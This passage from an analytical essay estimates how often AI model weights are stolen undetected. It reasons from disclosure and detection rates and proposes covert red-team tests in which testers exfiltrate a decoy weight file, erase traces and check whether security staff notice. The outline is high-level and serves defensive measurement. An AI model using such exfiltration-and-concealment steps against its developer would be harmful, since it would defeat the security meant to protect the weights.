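The total of 231 operations isn't enough to calculate *q*, which would require the list of targets. The published figures don't show how many of the operations the targets discovered. The Hindu mentions one operation that became public, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment centre, which came to light because of a technical error. Dividing one by 231 would give a *q* of about 0.4%, but the first evidence of that attack emerged in 2010, so it doesn't belong in a count for 2011.

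### A detection rate for weight theft

Of these methods, red-team tests at AI developers seem the most likely to produce a usable *d*, because developers can aim them at model weights and repeat them. Leaked files from people who had stolen weights would be better evidence, but nobody can plan to obtain them.

A suitable test would use a decoy file as large as a real model. A few managers would know about the test, but the security staff would not. The testers would copy the file out and remove the traces that a real thief would remove. The managers would then record whether anyone noticed the theft during the copying or over the following year. If the testers used a dangerous flaw, the managers could have it fixed as routine maintenance, without revealing that it had been used.

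Even 20 such tests would leave a wide margin of error, though the estimate would still be much better than a guess. If defenders discovered 4 of the 20 thefts, the estimate of *d* would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%.

Developers could then make their silence stronger evidence by telling a trusted third party, in confidence, about every theft they discover. Suppose that tests put *d* at 0.6 and that one discovered theft in three becomes public, so that *q* is 0.2, as before. If the third party hears of no thefts in 30 firm-years, the chance of public disclosure no longer matters, and the analyst can use 0.6 instead of 0.2. Silence is then about 8 times as likely at a rate of 3.2% as at 15%, instead of twice as likely, and the highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of silence falls from 50% to about 17% a year.

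These figures hold only for thieves who are as easy to notice as the testers. If a state's best hackers are half as likely to be discovered, *d* for them is 0.3, and the 17% rises to about 33%.
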